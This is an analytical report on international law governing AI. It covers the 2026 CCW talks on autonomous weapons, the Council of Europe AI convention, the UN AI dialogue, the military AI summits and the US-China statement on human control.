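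The restriction to military objects would have gone well beyond existing law. Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target while it does so. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC points out that the bus may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it, whereas a tank remains a military object. States that objected to this restriction did not weaken existing law, because existing law does not contain it.

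The text on legal review improved. In December it listed reviews among the things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations", although parties to the 1977 protocol are already obliged to conduct them. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the GGE to delete the "in addition" phrase so that the whole list could become binding. Judging by a statement from Türkiye, by September the paragraph on reviews was among those that used "must", with wording that accommodates states outside the protocol.

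Many of the other operational measures are not new. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. In den Bosch described the 2026 paragraph on such limits as essentially the 2023 language, with clarifications to make it usable.

### How "as far as possible" can lower a duty

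The deactivation clause is the best example of how a few extra words can affect an older rule. The December text said states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" or contain a mechanism such as self-destruction. Under the adopted report, states should do this only to the extent possible, according to 日本時事新聞.

Under Article 57 of the 1977 protocol, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The duty to verify targets, in the same article, requires everything "feasible", but the duty to cancel has no such limit. (The ICRC's study of customary law does include "everything feasible" when it describes the duty to cancel, so states outside the protocol already have more room.)

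Suppose the drones over the valley fly without a radio link because the enemy jams radio signals. Two hours after launch, the commander learns that a convoy of school buses has entered the area and that the drones may attack it, but she cannot recall them. A lawyer could argue that she broke the law at launch because she should have foreseen civilian traffic, yet used a weapon she could not stop over too large an area and for too long. With the new wording, the army can reply that states agreed on deactivation only as far as possible, and that it was not possible with this model, even though it was impossible only because the army bought drones without a link.

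The army's reply has some merit, since artillery shells are lawful and cannot be recalled either. But a shell lands within minutes, while the commander's information is still current, and a drone may search for hours. A requirement that every autonomous weapon be stoppable would be new, so states may reasonably limit it. The qualifier becomes harmful only if lawyers apply it to the existing duty to cancel an attack. If a weapon cannot be stopped, drafters could require a short flight and a small area, and state that the duty to cancel is unaffected.

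The word "feasible", which diplomats use more often, would have given armies more discretion. Several CCW protocols define it as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. An army could then argue that a radio link was possible but not feasible, because it would have made the drones easier to shoot down.

### What Article 2 of the CCW protects

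Article 2 of the CCW bars interpreting the Convention or its protocols as detracting from other obligations that IHL imposes on the parties. The 2011 cluster munitions draft contained a similar clause. If the weapons GGE's work became a protocol, Article 2 would stop a government from arguing that a clause on deactivation had replaced the duty to cancel an attack.

Like the clause in the UN cyber reports, Article 2 preserves existing obligations but does little to settle disputes about what they are. A government could still argue that the older duty was always narrower. In the school bus case, the army would deny that IHL ever required a radio link, and would cite the new clause as evidence that states had never thought it did.

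Article 2 also applies only to the Convention and its protocols. The September report is neither, and the instrument that states now plan may not be a protocol. Article 2 mentions only IHL, so it does not preserve human rights law. That matters because the ICRC fears that police forces would acquire weapons developed for armies. During the September session, Panama reminded delegates that IHL is not the only law that applies in armed conflict.

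The recommendations in the group's report contain qualifiers that governments can use in either direction. On 4 September, shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither created new obligations nor altered or expanded existing ones. It added that "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, and it refused to acknowledge the "must" clauses as settled customary law.

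The clauses Türkiye listed by number include paragraphs 31 and 32, which in the July draft prohibited weapons that cannot comply with IHL and weapons with unpredictable effects, respectively. The numbering may have shifted slightly by September. If Türkiye meant the first prohibition, it joined a consensus on one of the oldest principles of IHL while declining to confirm that the principle binds it as custom. The law stays the same, but anyone who cites the September report as evidence of custom now has to address Türkiye's statement.

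### The argument that existing IHL is enough

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued that a non-binding instrument would be best, because states could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice change. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

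The point about civilians is a strong argument against a complete ban, since a drone that checks its target until the last second may well be safer than an unguided shell fired at a map reference. The point is a weak argument against narrower proposals, such as a rule that users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, because the drone would pass that test.

At the September session the American delegate also said the text should state legal principles accurately and mark whatever was not law. He noted that the countries taking part belong to different treaties. Marking what is not law protects existing law as much as it limits new law, because readers of a document that mixes rules with good practice may mistake the rules for good practice. But American and Russian diplomats reportedly had the words "predictable and reliable" deleted from the text. Labelling those words as policy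 would also have met the concern about accuracy.

According to Jurist, Russia claimed in November that existing IHL already governs these weapons and cited an earlier paper of its own. In that paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia had sounded more encouraging on 3 September, when its delegate called the revised draft a step in the right direction and wanted a "truly practical, substantive document" for the conference. The two statements are compatible, since a practical document need not be binding.

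Israel voted against the latest UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October. In earlier years its delegates argued that international humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomy could make strikes more precise. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* lists Israel, India, Russia and the United States as countries that have persistently used the consensus rule to prevent progress.

*UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Guardian report that more than 100 states want a new law because they think autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. A government that argued this way about cyberspace would be close to claiming a gap in existing law. The ICRC avoids this problem by first treating IHL as fully binding, then asking for prohibitions that are "additional and complementary" to it. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and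 finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

Portugal was less careful, telling the September session that the legal framework for military AI is "lacking" or "not sufficiently clear". It probably meant to encourage flexibility, since it then reminded delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty. But an army accused of misusing an autonomous weapon could quote Portugal's description of the law and leave out the reminder.

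The claim that international humanitarian law (IHL) is enough would be more convincing if the states that make it agreed on what IHL requires. If IHL already forbids weapons with unpredictable effects, a treaty clause saying so would not add to their obligations. If it doesn't, the law has a gap that matters to anyone living near a battlefield. The United States can reply that armies are better placed than diplomats to work out the details, and that early rules often become outdated. Those are reasons for a treaty with a few general prohibitions and a procedure for updating the technical parts, like those in other protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

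A non-binding instrument could make existing legal duties look optional, because its drafters would probably write most of it with "should", including the parts that restate those duties, as in the December clause on legal reviews. A treaty ratified by a few dozen states could instead mislead people by presenting old duties as new ones that bind only its members.

### From the September report to the November mandate

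On the evening of Friday 4 September, the group's chair proposed to "stop the clock", a fiction common in UN talks that lets a meeting run past its deadline. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the 128 parties reached agreement on Saturday. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but thought it left open the possibility of talks on binding rules.

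On Thursday, before the last round of changes, Switzerland warned against "any further deletion or dilution", and Belgium said that any further changes should strengthen the text. The delegations that wanted a treaty accepted the weaker report because they expected negotiations to follow, in which they could restore what they had lost.

Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, states had proposed very different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Another proposal would have given negotiators until 2028, with 15 days of talks a year. The United States suggested ten days of talks a year on a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031.

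The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold's, in which the central sentence of the mandate changed as follows.

| Time | Verb | What states would write |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | "negotiate" | A "framework protocol" |
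| Friday night | "negotiate" | A "protocol" |
| Later that night | "negotiate" | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Later still | "negotiate" | The same, without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

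Løvold reports that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The conference's final document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, confirms most of this. It omits the word "negotiate" and requires the weapons GGE to work by consensus on an instrument whose nature remains undecided. The parties also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. But the document does not name the countries that objected, so the attributions to Russia come from Løvold and the Guardian. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

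The group's new mandate is to set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to autonomous weapons and how to carry them out, consider whether states need to codify and develop the law, and recommend whether they should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Løvold's description of the outcome as an instrument with "no clear content" is therefore too harsh. The previous mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) report, called only for "a set of elements of an instrument". The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate.

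The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the attention it received suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. A United Nations (2022) report shows that the weapons GGE received a mandate in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which did not lead to a treaty. The important difference was that the 2019 mandate specified a convention. The loss of the word "protocol" in November therefore mattered more than the loss of "negotiate", which disappeared several hours later.

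The most important change for existing law was to the instrument's purpose. On Thursday, bracketed wording suggested that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" the law, with new rules only "where necessary". The final mandate also puts existing IHL first and leaves the group to decide whether to develop it. If the group decides not to, it will produce a restatement of IHL that all 128 parties must accept. States that dislike a particular duty could then hold out for softer wording, and supporters of a treaty would gain no new prohibitions in return for agreeing to it.

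The group will meet for ten days a year, or 20 days in total before it reports in 2028. The seven states wanted more than 20 days in 2027 alone.

### The General Assembly as an alternative

Løvold concludes that states serious about limits on these weapons will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The most obvious place is the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the latest resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December.

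Support has grown since 2025, when 156 states backed a similar text, according to Stop Killer Robots. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 draft called on them to move on to negotiating. Under both texts the talks would have stayed in Geneva, so a vote for either was not a vote to negotiate in New York.

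Counts of the states ready to negotiate are more useful, though the numbers are smaller and each count measures something slightly different. In a joint paper, 42 states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis" to fulfil the group's mandate (United Nations, 2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text, and during the November conference it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Some of these states may only want talks that include the main military powers.

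Japan has expressed that worry most clearly. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it said it preferred effective rules to binding ones and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would limit Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The same could happen inside the CCW, whose parties need not join every protocol. For example, 111 of its 128 parties have joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

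A treaty from the General Assembly could contain the prohibitions that the consensus rule kept out of the September report. Article 2 of the CCW would not cover it, so its drafters would have to write their own clause to preserve IHL and, ideally, human rights law. They would also need to avoid suggesting that states that don't join may do whatever the treaty forbids. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly launched without the nuclear powers, is a model. Its preamble describes any use of nuclear weapons as contrary to IHL, so a state that stays out cannot cite the treaty as proof that it was free to use them. The nuclear powers reject that view of the law.

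States could still use both forums. The weapons GGE meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the CCW's parties meet on 10–12 November. The First Committee next meets in October 2027, between the GGE's second session and the parties' meeting, so governments will know how far the group has got before deciding whether to propose negotiations in New York.

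## The first AI treaty and the UN and summit forums on AI

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons may not produce a treaty for years, but governments finished a binding treaty on AI in general in 2024. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September that year. Critics complain that negotiators weakened it to keep US support. Existing law is detailed enough to test that complaint, because all 46 Council of Europe members belong to the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950, which people can enforce before a court in Strasbourg.

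A framework convention sets broad duties and lets each state decide how to carry them out. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a preparatory committee saw merit in this form in 2020 because detailed rules might be premature or obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to accept broad ones.

### What the treaty covers

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's (2024) AI treaty, a state's duties depend on who uses an AI system and why. Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies' use of AI, and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, and national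 defence is excluded. The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The main duties are largely procedural. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must have measures to ensure that the system is documented, that affected people can learn enough to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. States must also require developers and users to assess and reduce risks, and seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

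The Council of Europe (2024) reads the national security exemption narrowly in its explanatory report. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but Stoyanova thinks courts can use it as a supplementary guide.

### How the text changed

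The Council of Europe released several drafts during the talks. The table follows six subjects from the first draft through the one published in December 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023). Its account of the first draft relies on descriptions by Stoyanova and by the governments and bodies that commented on that draft.

| Subject | June 2022 | December 2023 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered directly, though some stricter rules apply only to the public sector | Three rival options | Each state chooses between the main duties and "other appropriate measures" |
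| National security | No separate exemption | Four rival wordings | Exempt |
| National defence | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty |
| Human review of decisions | A right | Its importance recognised | Not mentioned in the article on safeguards |
| Knowing that one is dealing with AI | A right | States ensure notice, or "seek to" | States "seek to" ensure notice, as the context requires |
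| Unacceptable uses | Some banned, including certain kinds of social scoring | States must create a mechanism for bans | States must "assess the need" for bans |

The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the talks reached a stalemate in January 2024. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to cover companies only in countries whose governments opted in. Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain agreed, and all five threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The European Union wanted to cover companies everywhere unless a government opted out. According to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, this opt-out would have applied only to certain duties and for a limited time.

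The default matters because a government that does nothing ends up with it. The adopted text has no default because it requires every member to declare its choice. It is closer to the American position, since the main duties apply to companies only where a government accepts them, but a government that refuses must still address the risks. The concession was meant to attract industrial states, like those in the 1994 seabed agreement. The United States signed the AI treaty on its first day and has not ratified it.

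Some of the resistance began earlier. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in which Switzerland asked for a distinction between public and private responsibility and Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad". Japan also listed provisions it considered too ambitious, including the rights to human review and to know that one is dealing with AI, neither of which was kept as a right.

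It is harder to tell who wanted the national security exemption, because the Council of Europe keeps its members' negotiating positions confidential and refused Stoyanova access to them in 2025. Three of the four draft wordings from December 2023 exempted security activities only if a state conducted them consistently with international law. A government that used AI for unlawful mass surveillance would have lost the exemption and broken the AI treaty as well as human rights law. The adopted text exempts such activities "with the understanding that" they are lawful, which is more like a reminder than a condition. Under this wording, the same surveillance would still violate human rights law but probably not the AI treaty.

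The defence exclusion was in the first draft, so nobody had to win it in the final rounds. The explanatory report traces its wording to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. The report also states that international law still covers military AI.

The negotiators also dropped draft articles on whistleblowers and on health and the environment. Other late changes strengthened the text. The adopted version bars states that choose "other appropriate measures" from using them to limit their human rights obligations. It also requires members that keep applying older agreements among themselves to do so consistently with the treaty's purpose, a condition missing from the December draft.

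According to the convention's explanatory report, 68 civil society and industry representatives were observers in the negotiations. But Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* repeats a Euractiv report that the committee excluded civil society from the drafting sessions at the request of the United States, which did not want countries' positions to become public.

### Whether it lowers existing protection

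Stoyanova concludes from the drafts that negotiators lowered the level of protection, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* likewise describes this as "dilution". Both are right about the drafts, but drafts are not binding, so weakening one does not weaken existing law. The ECHR is a better baseline for judging whether protection fell.

| Question | ECHR, 1950 | AI convention, 2024 |
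|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case against a state? | Anyone affected, in Strasbourg, after trying the national courts | No international court; members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means |
| Does it reach companies? | Indirectly, because states must protect people's rights from them | Indirectly, by a method each state chooses |
| Does it reach national security? | Yes, though security can justify limits on some rights | States need not apply it |
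| Does it reach the armed forces? | Yes, though states may suspend some rights in war | No |
| Must anyone keep records of an AI system or tell people about it? | No express rule | Yes, with qualifications |

The ECHR is stronger in the first four rows. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company had read an engineer's messages and dismissed him. The Strasbourg court found that Romania had violated his right to private life because its courts had not adequately protected him. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications lacked sufficient safeguards, even though the programme served national security. A government that leaves its intelligence agencies out of the AI treaty is still subject to that judgment.

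Article 21 of the AI treaty is a savings clause, which rules out any reading of the treaty that limits or otherwise affects rights guaranteed by a member's own laws or its other treaties. Article 22 lets each member grant wider protection than the treaty requires. Together, the two articles make the treaty a minimum standard. If Norway banned software that judges job applicants by their facial expressions, a company could not argue that the ban went further than the treaty allowed.

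Article 21 preserves only the treaties that a member has joined. The United States, for instance, belongs to the 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not to the ECHR. The article also omits customary law, although a treaty does not normally displace custom by failing to mention it.

The Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) describes the rule on companies as an opt-in mechanism under which each state decides "whether, and how" to apply the treaty's obligations. That is true of the main duties, but a state may not ignore companies' AI altogether. Under the explanatory report, addressing risks means more than acknowledging them, but voluntary measures are acceptable, which weakens the requirement. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together national legislators, welcomed the finished draft. But it objected to the unequal treatment of public and private actors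 and urged governments to accept the main duties for companies when they ratify, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reports a different criticism from Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group. He noted that the security exemption means the treaty would not affect how Israel uses AI to select targets in Gaza. He is right, but international humanitarian law governs those attacks regardless. The exemption would weaken that law only if a government cited it as a sign that military AI was unregulated, and the treaty's explanatory report rejects that inference.

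No government appears to have used the treaty to contest existing law. In the 2022 comments, Switzerland wanted the treaty to build on existing international law and expand it "only where necessary". In its comments, Microsoft praised the draft for building on work to address "legal gaps" created by modern AI, but a company's opinion is not evidence of customary international law. The explanatory report, by contrast, presents the treaty as a way to apply each member's existing human rights obligations to AI, without creating new ones or undermining the old.

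### A hiring system under the lighter regime

The explanatory report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. Suppose a company uses software to shortlist applicants for office jobs, and the software rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. Among 100 women and 100 men who are otherwise equally qualified, 30 women and 5 men have such a gap, often because they were raising children. The company shortlists 70 women and 95 men. The rejected women receive a standard email that does not mention the software.

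Suppose also that her country has ratified the AI treaty and applies its main duties to companies, as Norway has declared it will. The government would have to ensure that the company documented the system and assessed its risks, which would probably reveal the difference between 70 and 95. The government would also have to give her an effective way to complain and enough information to contest the decision.

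Ukraine has instead declared that it will take "other appropriate measures". A country that did the same could publish a voluntary code for recruiters, which the delivery company might ignore. Other members could object that a code nobody follows doesn't fulfil the treaty's purpose. They could raise this when the country reported to the conference of members, as it must within two years of joining, but no court could settle the dispute. If the company were recruiting for a ministry under contract, the treaty's main duties would apply whichever option the country had chosen, because they always cover companies acting for public authorities.

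The woman's rights under older treaties are the same in both countries. If her country belongs to the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women, it must work to eliminate discrimination by private businesses and ensure that employers apply the same selection criteria to both sexes. It cannot cite the voluntary code to justify its courts' refusal of her claim, because of Article 21 and the bar on using "other appropriate measures" to limit human rights obligations. Her claim under the ECHR would be less certain. The Strasbourg court has accepted that excluding people from private-sector jobs can interfere with their private life, but it might not consider a single rejection serious enough.

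Her main difficulty would be getting evidence, because she can see her own email but not the results for the other 199 applicants. Records kept under the AI treaty's main duties might have shown her the pattern. The lighter regime therefore denies her a new form of help but does not remove an existing right.

The treaty could still weaken older rights later. The Strasbourg court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the ECHR, and it tends to give governments more latitude where European states disagree. Stoyanova expects the AI treaty's principles to help develop human rights standards. A government accused of failing to protect applicants could try to use the same method to lower those standards, by arguing that European states agreed in 2024 that voluntary measures were enough for companies. Article 21 is a good but incomplete reply, because it controls how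 lawyers read the AI treaty, not how the court reads the ECHR. The argument would be weak today, when the EU and Norway have chosen the main duties, but stronger if most other states made Ukraine's choice.

### Signatures and entry into force

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did at a ministers' meeting in Moldova on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

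The treaty is not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's main duties to companies through its AI Act. No EU country has signed separately. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* argues that the treaty's value will depend on whether states outside Europe ratify it. The treaty would add least in Europe, where the ECHR already applies and the EU has its own legislation.

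### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other participants to discuss international cooperation, share good practice, and help AI contribute to development and narrow digital divides, according to the mandate quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Neither body has a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the resolution limits both to non-military AI.

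The military exclusion helps protect existing law, because no one can trade away a sentence on protecting hospitals in a forum that does not discuss war. But the line between military and civilian uses is often unclear. Soldiers at a checkpoint in occupied territory may use the same facial recognition software as a police force. IHL and human rights law both apply there, yet neither the Dialogue nor the Council of Europe's treaty is designed to cover such uses. A government could cite these exclusions to avoid discussing the subject, though the exclusions do not legally permit it to use the software as it likes.

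The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) calls it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members together. All of them could attend, but not all appear to have done so. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. CADE reports that over 1,000 outside organisations took part, which made the meeting much more open than the UN cyber forum that same month.

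There is little public evidence of what governments said about existing law. CADE's list of recurring themes includes protecting human rights and children, helping countries with little AI infrastructure, and international cooperation, but not a binding treaty or any dispute over whether existing law applies to AI. The list would probably omit a proposal from only one or two governments, so someone may still have claimed that there is a gap in existing law. Such claims do not seem to have dominated the meeting as they have dominated the cyber talks.

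Some of the pressure for a negotiated text comes from outside government. In January 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed combining scattered initiatives into a single framework instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate. The aim was to make national rules more compatible "while preserving national sovereignty". If governments took up the idea, they would need to word any reference to sovereignty carefully. Respect for sovereignty is part of existing law, but Russia's cyber proposals also use sovereignty to justify controlling what people read.

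### What the military AI summits ask for

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cannot bind anyone. They took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to a Spanish Foreign Ministry background page, the key principles from the first two included compliance with the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, along with human responsibility and appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force.

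Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that the 2026 summit produced 20 principles. The table lists the ones Dawn describes alongside existing law.

| The 2026 declaration | What IHL and related law already require |
|---|---|
| Affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | States answer for their armed forces, and commanders must prevent and punish violations |
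| Encourages clear chains of command and control | Armed forces must be under a responsible command |
| Calls for risk assessments and robust testing | Attackers must take feasible precautions; parties to the 1977 protocol must review new weapons |
| Calls for training for those who operate military AI | States must teach their forces IHL, but no rule specifically covers AI |
| Encourages sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security" | No general duty to do so |

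The last two rows contain most of what is new. The others largely repeat binding duties in a non-binding form, so readers may mistake a duty for advice, as they may with the UN's voluntary cyber norms. The declaration is also more general than IHL. An army could have a clear chain of command and thoroughly tested software and still launch an attack that causes excessive civilian deaths.

A 2023 American declaration on responsible military use of AI creates this problem more directly. It recommends that states take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their use of military AI is consistent with their obligations under IHL. Recommending these reviews makes sense for states outside the 1977 protocol, such as the United States, but parties to the protocol already have to conduct them, and every state already has to comply with IHL.

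The 2026 declaration published by REAIM opens by claiming that military AI, used appropriately, can facilitate compliance with international law, "including international humanitarian law, as applicable". The phrase "as applicable" has a harmless explanation, since humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and states have joined different treaties, but it could worry anyone who has followed Russia's use of "automatically" in the cyber talks. A resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 is clearer, affirming that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply throughout the life cycle of military AI.

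Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the declaration at the summit, Dawn reports, and neither the United States nor China was among them. About 60 had endorsed the Seoul text, including the United States but not China. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing countries. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, casts doubt on whether there will be a fourth summit.

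A state can refuse to endorse a declaration without contesting the law behind it. In its account of the summit, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China called on all countries to comply with IHL and keep weapon systems under human control. This was plainer than its appeal for "greater prudence" on IHL at the cyber talks in New York five months later. The two positions are compatible because China's doubts in New York concerned computer networks, but a diplomat could still quote the first statement against the second.

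### What the United States and China reported in November 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a second part of the agreement, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

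The other accounts are vaguer. Trump said that he and Xi agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.) Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

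The governments had been more precise about a narrower subject in November 2024. After Xi met President Joe Biden in Peru that month, both governments published written accounts affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These accounts were not a treaty either, but each government could at least hold the other to the same words.

Bessent's version could go further than IHL, which does not expressly require a human to take part in every military decision. But if only "major" military actions need a human, a government might infer that AI may conduct minor ones alone, a distinction IHL does not make. The duty to check that a target is military applies to a drone attack on one truck as well as to an air campaign. A person can also be "involved" in a decision by approving a list of 200 targets in a few minutes, without time to verify any of them.

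An oral agreement can be legally binding between states. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written treaties, but it expressly leaves open whether unwritten agreements are binding. But the leaders would have had to intend a legal obligation, and nothing either government has reported suggests they did. In the same month, the United States argued in Geneva that any new instrument on autonomous weapons should be non-binding.

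Neither government has presented the Shenzhen agreement as a substitute for existing law or as proof of a gap in it. The only evidence is one official's television interview and a few phrases from each side, which is too little to support a firmer conclusion. An army using the agreement as a defence would first have to establish its terms.

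## What new AI rules could add, and how to protect old ones

Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wanted companies to test frontier models, the most capable ones, before release and open them to independent evaluators. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. They also called for developing and using AI in line with international law. The law already in force requires little of what they asked for, so a new agreement could add a good deal without replacing existing rules.

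### Where existing law stops

International rules written for one technology, such as those on radio broadcasting, are exceptions, according to an article in Just Security. General rules answer many questions about what states may do to one another with AI. They help less while a company is still building a model and has not yet harmed anyone.

International law mostly binds states, so it reaches developers through their governments. The closest general rule is due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds on this rule to argue that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI, act prudently and cooperate against the threat. The argument is plausible, but a duty to regulate doesn't specify what a government must require of developers. The Council of Europe's AI treaty doesn't either.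 Its risk rules cover AI systems in general and not the capabilities of general-purpose models, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. The eight jurisdictions in that study that negotiated or signed the treaty therefore took on no duty aimed at such models.

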